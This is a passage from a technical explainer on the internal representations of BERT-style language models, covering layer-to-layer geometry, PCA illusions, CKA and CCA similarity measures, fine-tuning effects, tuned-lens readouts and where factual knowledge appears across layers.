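Luisto finds the small turns surprising, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, and suggests that the residual connections cause them. The arithmetic supports this, since adding a step of length 6 at right angles to a vector of length 16 gives a cosine of $16/\sqrt{16^2+6^2}$ = 0.94 between the old and new vectors. Even a random update of that size would therefore hardly turn the vector, so a high cosine between successive layers is not evidence that a block did little of importance. Small turns also add up to a larger one. After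 eleven of them, each in a new direction, the cosine with the starting vector would be $0.944^{11}$, or about 0.53.

Vector lengths grow for different reasons in BERT and ModernBERT. BERT normalises after every sublayer, which brings each vector to a length of 27.7 before the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are applied. If $\gamma$ were the same in every coordinate and $\beta$ were zero, a length of 16 would mean $\gamma$ = 0.58 and a length of 18 would mean $\gamma$ = 0.65. The growth comes from these learned parameters, not from information accumulating across layers. In ModernBERT, nothing rescales the running vector between blocks, so its length reflects what the blocks have added.

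### The same token in a changed sentence

Luisto's second version replaces "cat" with "computer", so "mouse" more plausibly means the device. "Cat" and "computer" are each a single token, so every other token keeps its position and $D_0$ is zero for "mouse".

Raw distances are hard to compare across layers because the spread of the vectors changes with depth. A distance of 3 at a layer where random tokens are on average 15 apart is the same relative shift as a distance of 5 where they are 25 apart. Dividing $D_\ell$ by the average distance between random tokens at that layer corrects for this.

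A shift also doesn't prove that the model has distinguished the two meanings, because any replacement would change the vector somewhat. The shift has to be compared with one from a replacement that keeps the meaning of "mouse", such as "dog" for "cat". If replacing "cat" with "computer" moves "mouse" by 9 at layer 8 and replacing it with "dog" moves it by 4, the extra 5 might reflect the change of meaning. If both move it by 9, the comparison gives no evidence that the model distinguished the meanings. Even a clear difference would need to recur across many ambiguous words.

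### What all tokens have in common

Part of every step is movement that all tokens share. Let $m^\ell$ be the average vector at layer $\ell$ over a large sample of general text. The step then splits into two parts:

$$x^{\ell+1}-x^\ell=\left(m^{\ell+1}-m^\ell\right)+\left[(x^{\ell+1}-m^{\ell+1})-(x^\ell-m^\ell)\right]$$

A token's movement between layers is the shift in the average vector, which is the same for every token, plus the change in the token's offset from that average, which is specific to the token. For example, suppose the average moves from (15, 0, 0) to (17, 0, 0) while a token moves from (15, 3, 0) to (17, 0, 3). The cosine between the token's two vectors is 0.97. After subtracting the averages, the vectors are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and their cosine is 0. The token has turned 90 degrees relative to the others, but the raw cosine barely reflects this.

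Luisto suggests that the last step is large because the last layer is the most sensitive to retraining. Part of the step may also be movement that all the tokens share. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single coordinate contributed 88% of the average cosine similarity at layer 11 but 69% at layer 12. If that coordinate shrinks in the last block, all the tokens take a large step together. Measuring the steps again with the averages subtracted would show how much of the jump remains.

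Some GPT-style models also behave differently at the last layer. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a token's later positions from its earlier ones, using a rotation and a stretch estimated from thousands of paths. The error was unexpectedly large at the last layer in Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning caused this. Luisto saw the jump in a BERT model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning can't explain every such case.

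### Why path plots look so orderly

When Luisto plotted the paths of all the tokens with PCA, the tokens seemed to move in the same direction. According to the thesis, this is partly a "PCA illusion". If all the tokens change strongly in the same few coordinates, the PCA axes will show those changes. Plots of only one or two tokens looked less uniform.

The illusion can be strong, as in an idealised case where 100 tokens start at the same point and each take 12 steps of length 6. In each step, a token moves 2 units in a direction common to all and 5.66 units in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. It ends up 24 units along the common direction and 68 along its own. The first PCA axis lies close to the common direction and has a variance of about 60. Every other axis has a variance of at most 16, because only one token moves along each token's own direction. On the plot,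 the tokens travel about 25 units along the first axis and typically 7 along the second, so they appear to move together, but the two axes account for less than 5% of the variance.

PCA also makes a single random path look smooth. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied plots of how a network's weights change during training, but their mathematics applies to any path. They considered a walk of $n$ random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. As $n$ grows, the share of the variance on the $k$-th axis approaches

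$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

which is 61% for the first axis and 15% for the second. The walk's position on axis $k$ after $t$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac1k\cos\left(\frac{\pi kt}{n}\right)$$

Since $\cos 2\alpha=2\cos^2\alpha-1$, plotting the walk on the first two axes gives an arc of a parabola. The walk seems to turn once and come back on the other side, though every step was random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it matched these curves very closely.

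BERT's paths are much shorter, but the effect already appears at that length. For a random walk of 13 points in a high-dimensional space, the exact shares of variance on the first two axes are 61% and 16%. A plot of one token that covers 77% of the variance therefore captures no more than a plot of a random walk would, and a smooth bend between the early and late layers is not evidence of two phases of processing. If a long walk also drifts steadily in one direction, its first axis picks out the drift, and the remaining axes behave like those of a walk without drift.

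Several controls help to separate a real pattern from one that PCA produces:

- Random walks with the same step lengths as the token, drawn with the same method, show how much of the path's shape needs no explanation.
- A model with random weights shows what the architecture produces without training.
- Subtracting each layer's general-text average removes the common movement.
- Shared axes, fitted once to all layers, prevent apparent jumps that come only from a change of axes. Subtracting the averages first stops common movement from taking over the shared axes.

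Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through the layers of a 24-layer GPT-2. The paths formed a tight bundle. Sequences of random tokens formed a bundle along a similar route, so the general route of the paths doesn't depend on the text making sense. But a linear classifier could separate the two bundles at every layer, so the differences between paths did carry information about the text.

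With random weights, the tokens still moved away from their starting points in nearly straight, parallel lines, so parallel paths alone aren't a sign of training. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13–24, the paths stopped at layer 12 and only spread out around their positions there. How the paths bend and how far they spread do depend on training. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that meaning lies in how each path deviates from the average path.

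### Comparing whole layers with CKA and CCA

Step lengths describe tokens one at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers as wholes by asking whether they arrange the same tokens in the same way. Put the vectors of $n$ tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix $X$, put the vectors of the same tokens at another layer into the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Then

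$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from making a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens at each layer and taking the cosine between the two tables. The result runs from 0 to 1. As *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) notes, it stays the same when one rotates a layer's vectors or multiplies them all by one number. The two layers can even have different widths or come from different models.

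Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older alternative. It finds a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the tokens' positions correlate most strongly, then repeats this with directions uncorrelated with those already found. One can then average the resulting correlations. Reversible linear changes to $X$ or $Y$ don't affect the result, even if they stretch some directions more than others.

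Four tokens are enough to show how the two measures differ. Let the first layer be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the second layer multiply the first coordinate by 3. Then $X^\top Y$ has 12 and 4 on its diagonal, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 4, and $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 4:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{12^2+4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}}=\frac{160}{5.66\times36.2}=0.78$$

| Relation between the two layers | CKA | Average CCA |
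|---|---|---|
| Second is the first, rotated and doubled | 1 | 1 |
| Second has one coordinate three times as large | 0.78 | 1 |
| Both share one coordinate with values of ±10; their other coordinates, with values of ±1, are unrelated | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

As the last row shows, one large coordinate can make the CKA score almost perfect even when half the coordinates are unrelated. This matters for BERT because its outlier dimensions are large coordinates of this kind.

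Ben-Artzy and Schwartz make the same point about directions of high variance. They whiten both sets of vectors before computing CKA, transforming them so that general text has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. In the last row of the table, whitening lowers CKA to 0.5. As with standardising, the transformation should be computed from general text, and they used 10,000 tokens. Whitening can magnify noise, so it helps to report CKA both with and without it.

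CCA needs many more tokens than dimensions. After the means are subtracted, 1,000 tokens span at most 999 independent directions. Two sets of 768 directions must then overlap in at least 537, and each shared direction gives a perfect correlation even if the layers are unrelated. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes CKA as an improvement on CCA, but CKA has a milder version of the same problem. For $n$ tokens with unrelated vectors spread evenly in $p$ dimensions, CKA is about $p/(n+p)$, which for 768 dimensions is 0.43 with 1,000 tokens and 0.03 with 25,000. Shuffling the order of the tokens in one layer and recomputing the score gives the baseline for a particular sample.

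A single token can also dominate CKA. If two layers have one coordinate each, and four tokens have the values 1, 1, −1, −1 in the first and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the second, their CKA is 0. Adding a fifth token with the value 20 in both layers raises it to 0.98. Conversely, if both layers contain 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, their CKA is 1, but changing the last value to 20 in only one layer lowers it to 0.01. Before interpreting a CKA value from BERT, one should leave out [CLS] and [SEP] and recompute it without the few tokens furthest from the mean.

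The overlap between nearest neighbours is less affected by such tokens, because each token counts equally. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours in two models and computed the share that appeared in both lists. Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention, had a high overlap at similar depths, although whitened CKA on general text showed pronounced differences between them. Neighbour overlap misses changes in the overall arrangement of the tokens, so the two measures complement each other.

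### How similar are BERT's layers?

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared layers within and between BERT, GPT-2, XLNet, ELMo and related models. They used newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and represented each word by its last subword piece. Within a model, neighbouring layers were the most similar. Between BERT-base and BERT-large, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 6 of 12 resembled layer 12 of 24 more than layer 6 of 24.

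The high similarity between neighbouring layers says little about what BERT has learned, because the residual connection carries most of each vector into the next layer. Take vectors of length 16 spread evenly in all directions, and let every block add an update of length 6 in a random direction. With many tokens, the CKA between layers 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{16^2}{16^2+6^2}=0.88$$

and between layers 0 and 11 it is $16^2/(16^2+11\times6^2)$ = 0.39. Rescaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change this. A chart of every layer against every other would have the familiar bright diagonal that fades with distance, although the blocks add nothing but noise. Wu and colleagues indeed found high similarity between the layers of models with random weights.

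A fairer comparison looks for neighbouring layers that are less similar than this baseline predicts. Another option is to compare the blocks' outputs before the residual addition. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used these outputs from fine-tuned BERTs, though only because the vectors after the addition were harder to extract. It also turns CKA into a true distance by taking the arccosine. A CKA of 1 becomes a distance of 0, 0.98 becomes 0.20 and 0.90 becomes 0.45, so values that look almost equal on the CKA scale can be much further apart as distances.

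Wu and colleagues also compared individual coordinates. For each coordinate at one layer, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate at another layer, then averaged these correlations. The scores were high between layers of one model and low between different models. This is expected, since the residual connection ties coordinates together within a model but not across models. Different models were still fairly similar by CKA, so they seem to arrange words in related ways while using different coordinates.

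Early layers are the most alike across models. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they are closer to the input, which is the same text for every model. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* also found that the first few layers were the most similar in eight-layer models trained on different languages, with translated sentences as input. Encoders with random weights had lower similarity scores than trained ones. Shared input words can't explain this similarity, so the early layers of these models must have learned partly similar arrangements.

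### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and used CKA to compare each layer with the same layer of the original model. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The top layers changed most and the bottom layers least. SST-2 affected the top layers more than the other tasks did, perhaps because it is the only task whose input is a single sentence.

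This pattern doesn't prove that training changed the upper blocks more. Even if training altered every block by the same amount, the differences could accumulate with depth, because the vector at layer 12 has passed through twelve altered blocks and the vector at layer 1 through only one. To measure the change in one block alone, one can give the fine-tuned block the original model's vectors as input and compare its output with that of the original block.

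Wu and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones, which took less time than fine-tuning the whole model and gave comparable results. This is better evidence that the lower layers need little change. They may well change when they aren't frozen, but these tasks don't seem to require it.

*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports that the layers of a fine-tuned model fall into groups with similar representations. If the later layers are similar, removing some should do little harm to performance, and the paper's experiments with shortened models agree with earlier work on skipping BERT's later layers to save time. Fine-tuning can thus change the late layers greatly from the original model while making them more like each other.

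These results suggest that a fine-tuned model's early layers may resemble the original BERT's closely enough for older findings to apply, but its late layers may not. Wu and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different tasks differ more in their top layers than in their bottom layers, so findings about one model's late layers may not carry over to another.

### Layer-wise representation dynamics

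*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, May 2026) combines three kinds of measurement that the sections above treat separately. It applies them to 31 models on 30 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. Thirteen are encoders trained to produce text embeddings, most of them based on BERT. Twelve are GPT-style models adapted for the same purpose, and six are ordinary GPT-style models. The paper combines the token vectors of each text into one vector, so each row represents a text, but the same formulas also apply to single tokens.

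Their first family follows the main directions of the whole layer. For each model and task, they find the number $r$ of principal directions that cover 95% of the final layer's variance, then take the top $r$ directions at every layer. Two such sets of directions have $r$ angles between them, and the distance between layers $a$ and $b$ is

$$d_{a,b}=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_r^2}$$

With $r$ = 2 and angles of 0.3 and 0.4 radians, the distance is 0.5. Speed is the distance between neighbouring layers. Curvature describes how sharply the path bends over three consecutive layers. It equals four times the area of the triangle with sides $d_{\ell,\ell+1}$, $d_{\ell+1,\ell+2}$ and $d_{\ell,\ell+2}$, divided by the product of the three sides.

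The second family of methods measures how many neighbours a text keeps from one layer to the next. Jiang and colleagues find the text's 20 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity at two successive layers, then divide the number of neighbours in both lists by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. If 12 of the 20 stay, the score is 12/28 = 0.43.

The third family compares each layer with the final layer. It links nearby texts into groups at a range of distance thresholds and measures how much information the groups at one layer give about those at the final layer. For example, if the final layer groups four texts as AB and CD, a layer with the same groups gives one bit of information, and a layer with the groups AC and BD gives none. At strict thresholds, many texts may be in groups of their own at both layers, which makes the score high even if the layers have little in common.

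On average, the encoders' curvature peaked 56% of the way up and their neighbour retention was about the same in the early and late layers. The adapted GPT-style models peaked at 89% and kept more neighbours in the late layers. Jiang and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier evidence that encoders concentrate their processing in the middle. The results for individual models don't support that reading very well. Three of the encoders are based on the same BERT-base architecture:

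| Model | Depth of curvature peak | Late minus early neighbour retention | Average speed | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.11 | −0.124 | 10.3 | 0.156 |
| GTE-base | 0.50 | −0.006 | 15.3 | 0.110 |
| BGE-base | 0.77 | +0.101 | 14.3 | 0.116 |

E5-base peaks near the bottom and BGE-base near the top. Since these three models share an architecture, their further training must account for much of the difference, and one can't infer the original BERT's pattern from any of them. The average for all 13 encoders is 0.56, with a range from 0.08 to 0.99.

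Speed and curvature are also not fully independent. If the three sides of the triangle are about equal, its curvature is $\sqrt3$ divided by the side, so a slower path has a higher curvature. In all 13 encoders, average speed times average curvature is between 1.58 and 1.69, so the triangles are close to equilateral, and the layer two ahead is hardly further away than the next one. Jiang and colleagues report higher curvature for classification tasks and higher speed for retrieval, but for encoders these are nearly the same finding. The differences are also small. Curvature is 0.137 for classification and 0.132 for retrieval, while speed is 12.3 for classification and 12.7 for retrieval. Speed also tends to rise with $r$, which varies between models, so a faster model may simply have more directions to compare.

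They tested whether the measures can predict, without any labelled data, which embedding model will do well. Across the 25 embedding models, the distance between the first and last layers had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with benchmark scores, and the correlation was significant on 28 of the 30 tasks. The measures based on neighbours and on groups had average correlations of 0.58 and 0.52. But the set mixes small encoders with models of up to about 9 billion parameters, so model type or size may explain part of the correlation. Separate results for encoders of similar size would be more useful to someone choosing between BERT-type models.

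The other test was to remove layers without retraining. Jiang and colleagues used five models, two of them encoders, on three tasks. They protected the first and last three layers and removed a share of the rest, starting with those that a measure marked as least important. These are the average changes in score, in per cent:

| Layers removed first | 5% removed | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
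| Random | −4.8 | −4.1 | −5.9 | −12.1 |
| Low speed and curvature | −2.1 | −8.8 | −19.6 | −21.3 |
| Most neighbours kept | −9.5 | −14.9 | −15.1 | −15.5 |
| Groups most informative about the final layer's | −5.1 | −7.0 | −2.4 | −6.1 |

Only the last rule beat random removal at 15% and 20%, and its advantage was largest for the encoders. With 15 combinations of model and task, a few bad cases can shift the averages a great deal. Still, the second and third rules often did more damage than random removal, even though they removed layers that barely moved the main directions or that left most neighbours in place. A small change in the geometry can greatly affect the output, so one can't judge a layer's importance from how far it moves the vectors.

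## Which word a vector still carries, and which word it predicts

There are two ways to assign a word to a token's vector at a given layer, such as layer 7. One is to infer which input token the vector came from. The other is to apply the masked-word head at that layer, instead of after the last block, and take the word it predicts. For a visible word, both methods often return the same word, although they measure different things.

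### Recovering the input token

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested how well a vector in uncased BERT-base still identifies its own token. For each vector $x_i^\ell$, they looked for the nearest input vector in the same text:

$$\hat\imath=\arg\min_j\ d\left(g_\ell(x_i^\ell),\,s_j\right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the sum of token $j$'s input, position and segment embeddings, and $d$ is cosine or Euclidean distance. The function $g_\ell$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned map from layer-$\ell$ vectors back to input vectors. The lookup succeeds if $\hat\imath=i$. The experiment used 408 short texts, with 21,723 tokens in total, and never split a text between training and test data.

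| Map | Learned at | Tested at | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Layers 1–12 | High up to layer 4, then a steady fall |
| Linear, cosine | Layer 12 | Layer 12 | 93% |
| Linear, cosine | Layer 12 | Earlier layers | 94% or more, mostly rising towards layer 1 |
| Linear, cosine | Layer 1 | Layers 11 and 12 | Below 70% |
| Small network, Euclidean | Layer 11 | Layer 11 | 82% |

Much of the fall after layer 4 is therefore a change of coordinates that a linear map can undo. The maps also transfer better to earlier layers than to later ones. The information that identifies a token at layer 12 is already present at layer 1, but some of the identifying information at layer 1 later disappears or changes form.

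The 93% is easier to reach than it sounds because each lookup chooses among 58 tokens on average, rather than the 30,000 in the vocabulary. The input vectors also include position embeddings, so lookups could be 100% accurate even if the vectors kept only their positions. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, but what remains might be enough to tell 58 positions apart. A lookup in the full table of token embeddings, which contain no position information, would be a stricter test.

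*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors in GPT-style models, and provides an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a model's internal vectors. This suggests that vectors generally keep enough information to recover the input. The proof doesn't cover encoders, but if something similar holds for them, a recovery rate measures how easily a particular map can find the token rather than whether the vector still contains the information.

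### Losing a word and rebuilding it

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied how the training task affects what information a vector keeps. They trained their own models rather than using BERT. Each model had six layers and 512 numbers per vector. One was trained to translate, one to predict the next word and one to predict masked words. All three had the same architecture, training text and starting weights, so differences between them should come from the task.

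They measured mutual information, the number of bits that a vector gives about a word. This is hard to estimate for continuous vectors, so they first sorted the vectors into clusters. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means (which puts nearby points together), and computed

$$I(T;C)=\sum_{t,c}p(t,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

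where $t$ is the token and $c$ the cluster. Suppose there are two equally common words and two equally large clusters. If each cluster contains only one of the words, the cluster gives 1 bit about the word. If each contains a 3:1 mixture, it gives 0.19 bits.

Information about the current token fell with depth in the next-word model, and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. A token's vector can regain information because attention can bring it back from other positions.

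In a second measurement, Voita and colleagues looked only at positions where a random word had replaced the original. With depth, the vectors at these positions lost information about the input word and gained information about the original word. The top layers therefore rebuild the word the model predicts, which is the same as the input word when no replacement has been made.

BERT's training may explain why its vectors lose information about a visible word. When a position chosen for prediction shows an ordinary word instead of [MASK], that word is wrong half the time, so the model also has to use the context.

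Brunner and colleagues report a gradual decline in BERT-base and no rebuilding, but the two studies used different models and methods. Voita and colleagues used k-means, which groups vectors by distance and so can miss a small coordinate that a learned map could still use. They confirmed their curve by checking how many of a vector's nearest neighbours are the same word, but that test also depends on distance. Words become harder to tell apart by distance in the middle layers of their masked-word model, which doesn't prove that the information has gone.

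### Applying the masked-word head early

The second method starts by masking a word and running the sentence through BERT. One then takes the vector at the masked position from layer $\ell$, feeds it to the masked-word head, and lists the most probable words:

$$p^\ell=\mathrm{Head}(x^\ell)$$

For GPT-style models, researchers call this the logit lens. It costs nothing to try, but the head learned to work only with vectors from the last layer. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, compared the raw head with a corrected version on the 24-layer BERT-large. These are the top three predictions for "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK].":

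| Layer | Raw head | Corrected with a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
| 24 | september, november, december | (the same) |

At layer 12, the raw output looks like noise, while the corrected output shows that the vector already calls for a date.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why the raw head fails. Later blocks may add a similar vector to every token, and the head relies on that addition. Outlier dimensions differ between layers, and the way coordinates vary together drifts with depth. The raw head is also biased towards some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and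 a large Pythia model.

Correcting an intermediate vector before decoding it can change the predicted word. In a toy model, the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "the", with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the head only takes dot products with these vectors and applies a softmax. At a masked position, the layer-6 vector is (1, 2). Applied directly to this vector, the head gives scores of 1, 2 and −3, so it predicts "dog" with a probability of 73% and "cat" with 27%. But in this model, a layer-6 vector of (1, 0) usually becomes (0, 2) by the last layer, and (0, 1) usually becomes (2, 0). A linear map fitted to such pairs swaps the coordinates and doubles them, which turns (1, 2) into (4, 2). The same head then predicts "cat" with a probability of 88%.

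### Three repairs

Yom Din and colleagues fit a matrix $A_\ell$ that brings layer-$\ell$ vectors as close as possible to the final vectors of the same tokens, and then apply the original head. Belrose and colleagues add a constant vector and judge the map by its predictions. Their tuned lens is

$$p^\ell=\mathrm{Head}(A_\ell x^\ell+b_\ell)$$

and training makes $p^\ell$ match the final layer's probabilities. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, retrain the whole head separately for each layer.

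| Repair | Weights per layer in BERT-base | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map (Yom Din and colleagues) | 590,000 | The final vector |
| Tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues) | 591,000 | The final probabilities |
| Retrained head (Wallat and colleagues) | About 24 million | The original word |

The more weights a repair has, the more it can learn by itself. A head trained on the original words can even improve on BERT's own answer, whereas the tuned lens is trained only to match that answer. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses a narrower map, which passes the vector through a layer 1% as wide as the model. In BERT-base, that layer would hold about 8 numbers, and the map would need only about 12,000 weights.

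To read predictions from an encoder, the repair should be trained on masked positions. Yom Din and colleagues fitted their BERT maps only to [MASK] vectors, so the maps may not work on visible words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the tuned lens to protein models that predict masked amino acids. It also trains the maps on masked tokens, and it compares each layer's predictions with the final ones only on those tokens. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens mainly for models that normalise before each sublayer, as ModernBERT does, so it needs checking on the original BERT.

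In the first ten layers of BERT-large, the raw head's top word was almost never among the final layer's top ten. With the linear map, the head's top word matched the final layer's more than 25% of the time from layer 3 onwards. Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand, for 50 sentences at every layer, whether the top five words fitted the sentence grammatically. With the map, 85.4% of the words fitted, compared with 52.8% without it.

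They conclude that BERT often predicts its final output in early layers, but that depends on what counts as "often". When they let the model stop as soon as the corrected head was confident, it needed about 19 of the 24 layers on average to agree with the final answer 95% of the time.

Some agreement in early layers may also arise without context. In GPT-style models, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that "the" dominated the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers. When a vector holds little information about the word to be predicted, a map fitted to it does best by predicting common words, which are sometimes right. Masked positions in BERT provide a baseline. At layer 0, the vector contains only the embeddings of [MASK], the position and the segment, so a map fitted there can't use any other word in the sentence. Only agreement above the layer-0 level shows that the vector contains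 information from other words.

### Facts that the last layer misses

Wallat and colleagues used their retrained heads to study where BERT-base stores facts. They counted how often each layer's top prediction was correct on about 52,000 sentences with a one-token answer, such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]". The last layer was right 29% of the time on T-REx, a set that covers 41 types of relation, and 10–15% of the time on the other three sets.

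Accuracy rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. But the last layer missed some facts that an earlier layer got right. These made up 18% of all the facts found on T-REx and about 33% on the other sets. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", layer 10 predicted "Philadelphia", but the last layer ranked it 26th.

The size of this effect depends on the counting method. The paper's formula takes the accuracy of the best single layer, while its text describes counting every fact that any layer gets right. The second reading fits the numbers better, since accuracy on T-REx generally rises with depth. But counting this way gives the model twelve attempts at each fact. Suppose the last layer gets 29% of the facts right, and each of the other eleven layers has an independent 1% chance of guessing any fact that the last layer misses. Together, those eleven layers would guess about 10% of the missed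 facts, or 7% of all facts, and the last layer would appear to miss a fifth of the facts that any layer gets right.

Real guesses aren't independent, but their chance of being right can also exceed 1%, because a few answers such as "London" are correct for many people's birthplaces. To reduce the role of luck, one could count only facts that two neighbouring layers get right in several phrasings. Luck matters less in the comparison by relation type, where the effect is smaller. An earlier layer did significantly better than the last on three of the 41 types (7%).

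They repeated the test on fine-tuned models. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary masked words. They retrained the head of the models fine-tuned on other tasks before measuring this loss.

| Model | Relation types better at an earlier layer | Masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 7% | 2.12 |
| Ranking passages (MS MARCO) | 2% | 2.06 |
| Masked words (MS MARCO) | 10% | 1.93 |
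| Masked words (SQuAD) | 12% | 1.76 |
| Question answering (SQuAD 2) | 17% | 2.78 |
| Name tagging | 26% | 3.76 |
| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 43% | 2.93 |

Wallat and colleagues found that all the models they plotted by layer were nearly alike up to layer 6, and that most of the losses came in the top layers. They reported forgetting of 35% for the ranking model and 53% for the question-answering model, though these models were trained on different texts.

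The models trained for question answering and name tagging do worse on facts partly because it has become harder to read any word from their vectors. A masked-word loss of 3.76 means that the head typically gives the right word a probability of 2%, compared with 12% for the original BERT. The two models with further masked-word training predict ordinary masked words better than BERT does but generally do worse on facts, so a general decline in word prediction can't explain their lower scores on facts.

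### Which kinds of word appear first

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, used BERT's unmodified prediction head. They masked the 55,590 tokens in a collection of English web reviews one at a time and recorded the top prediction at all 13 layers of BERT-base. They then checked whether each prediction matched the original word, or at least its part of speech.

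To summarise when a score rises, they computed an expected layer from the gains $\Delta_\ell$ over the layer before:

$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Delta_\ell}$$

If accuracy is 10% at layer 0, 40% at layer 1 and 50% from layer 2 on, the expected layer is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 1.25. Equal gains at every layer would give 6.5.

| Word class | Expected layer, part of speech | Expected layer, exact word |
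|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3.68 | 5.22 |
| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Prepositions | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

BERT tends to predict the right part of speech for a masked word in earlier layers than the word itself, and it tends to predict words from small classes earlier than words from large ones. In "they fixed my [MASK] doors", where the original word was "garage", layer 3 predicts "own", "new" and "prison", and layer 12 predicts "car", "garage" and "front". Pronouns are an exception among the small classes, and object pronouns such as "us" have an expected layer of about 8, perhaps because BERT has to determine whom they refer to.

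Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that low scores in the middle layers may only mean that the head doesn't suit those vectors. The ranking of the classes would still hold if the fit improved with depth equally for all words, but the head's bias toward certain words could raise the scores of some classes. For example, a head that predicts "the" almost everywhere at layer 2 gets many determiners right without using the sentence. Counting how often it predicts "the" where the original was a noun would reveal this. Repeating the experiment with a tuned lens would show whether the model forms its noun predictions late or the head just can't read them earlier.

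### Masked positions, visible words and what a readout licenses

At a masked position, all information about the missing word comes from the context, so the readout is a prediction. At a visible position, the word's input embedding enters at layer 0, and the head compares vectors with those same embeddings, so it may just return the input word. Belrose and colleagues found that in two GPT-style models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the raw head's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers.

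Replacing a word in the input shows whether a vector still carries that word or predicts one from context. Suppose "soup" replaces "door" in "the bear waited for the door to open". If a corrected head gives "soup" at that position at layer 3 and "door" at layer 11, the vector has shifted from carrying the input word to predicting one that fits the context. With the original sentence, the head would give "door" at both layers, and the shift would not show.

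In either case, a readout shows only that this map can recover a word from this vector. The model's final prediction may still be a different word. In the toy model above, the corrected head predicted "cat" at layer 6 because that is the usual outcome for such a vector, but later attention might bring in "barked" and produce a final vector of (1, 3), which gives "dog" a probability of 88%. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of this kind of overwriting, and adds that information the model uses later may never appear among the top words.

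A better map still has this problem because it is trained to match the final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the raw head does. If BERT represents a date in general before it predicts "september", a map trained only to match the final word may show the month at layers that represent only the general idea. The first layer where the right word appears also may not be the layer that computed it. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), such readouts test how accessible a prediction is, and can't by themselves identify the layers that compute it.

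## Finding which tokens have been mixed into a representation

If the vector at the position of "soup" comes to predict "door", the information for that prediction must have come from other tokens. This flow of information from other tokens into a token's representation is called context mixing. In BERT it happens only through attention, so attention weights are the obvious way to measure it, but they leave out most of what a block does to a vector. Later measures account for more of the block's operations.

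### Attention weights

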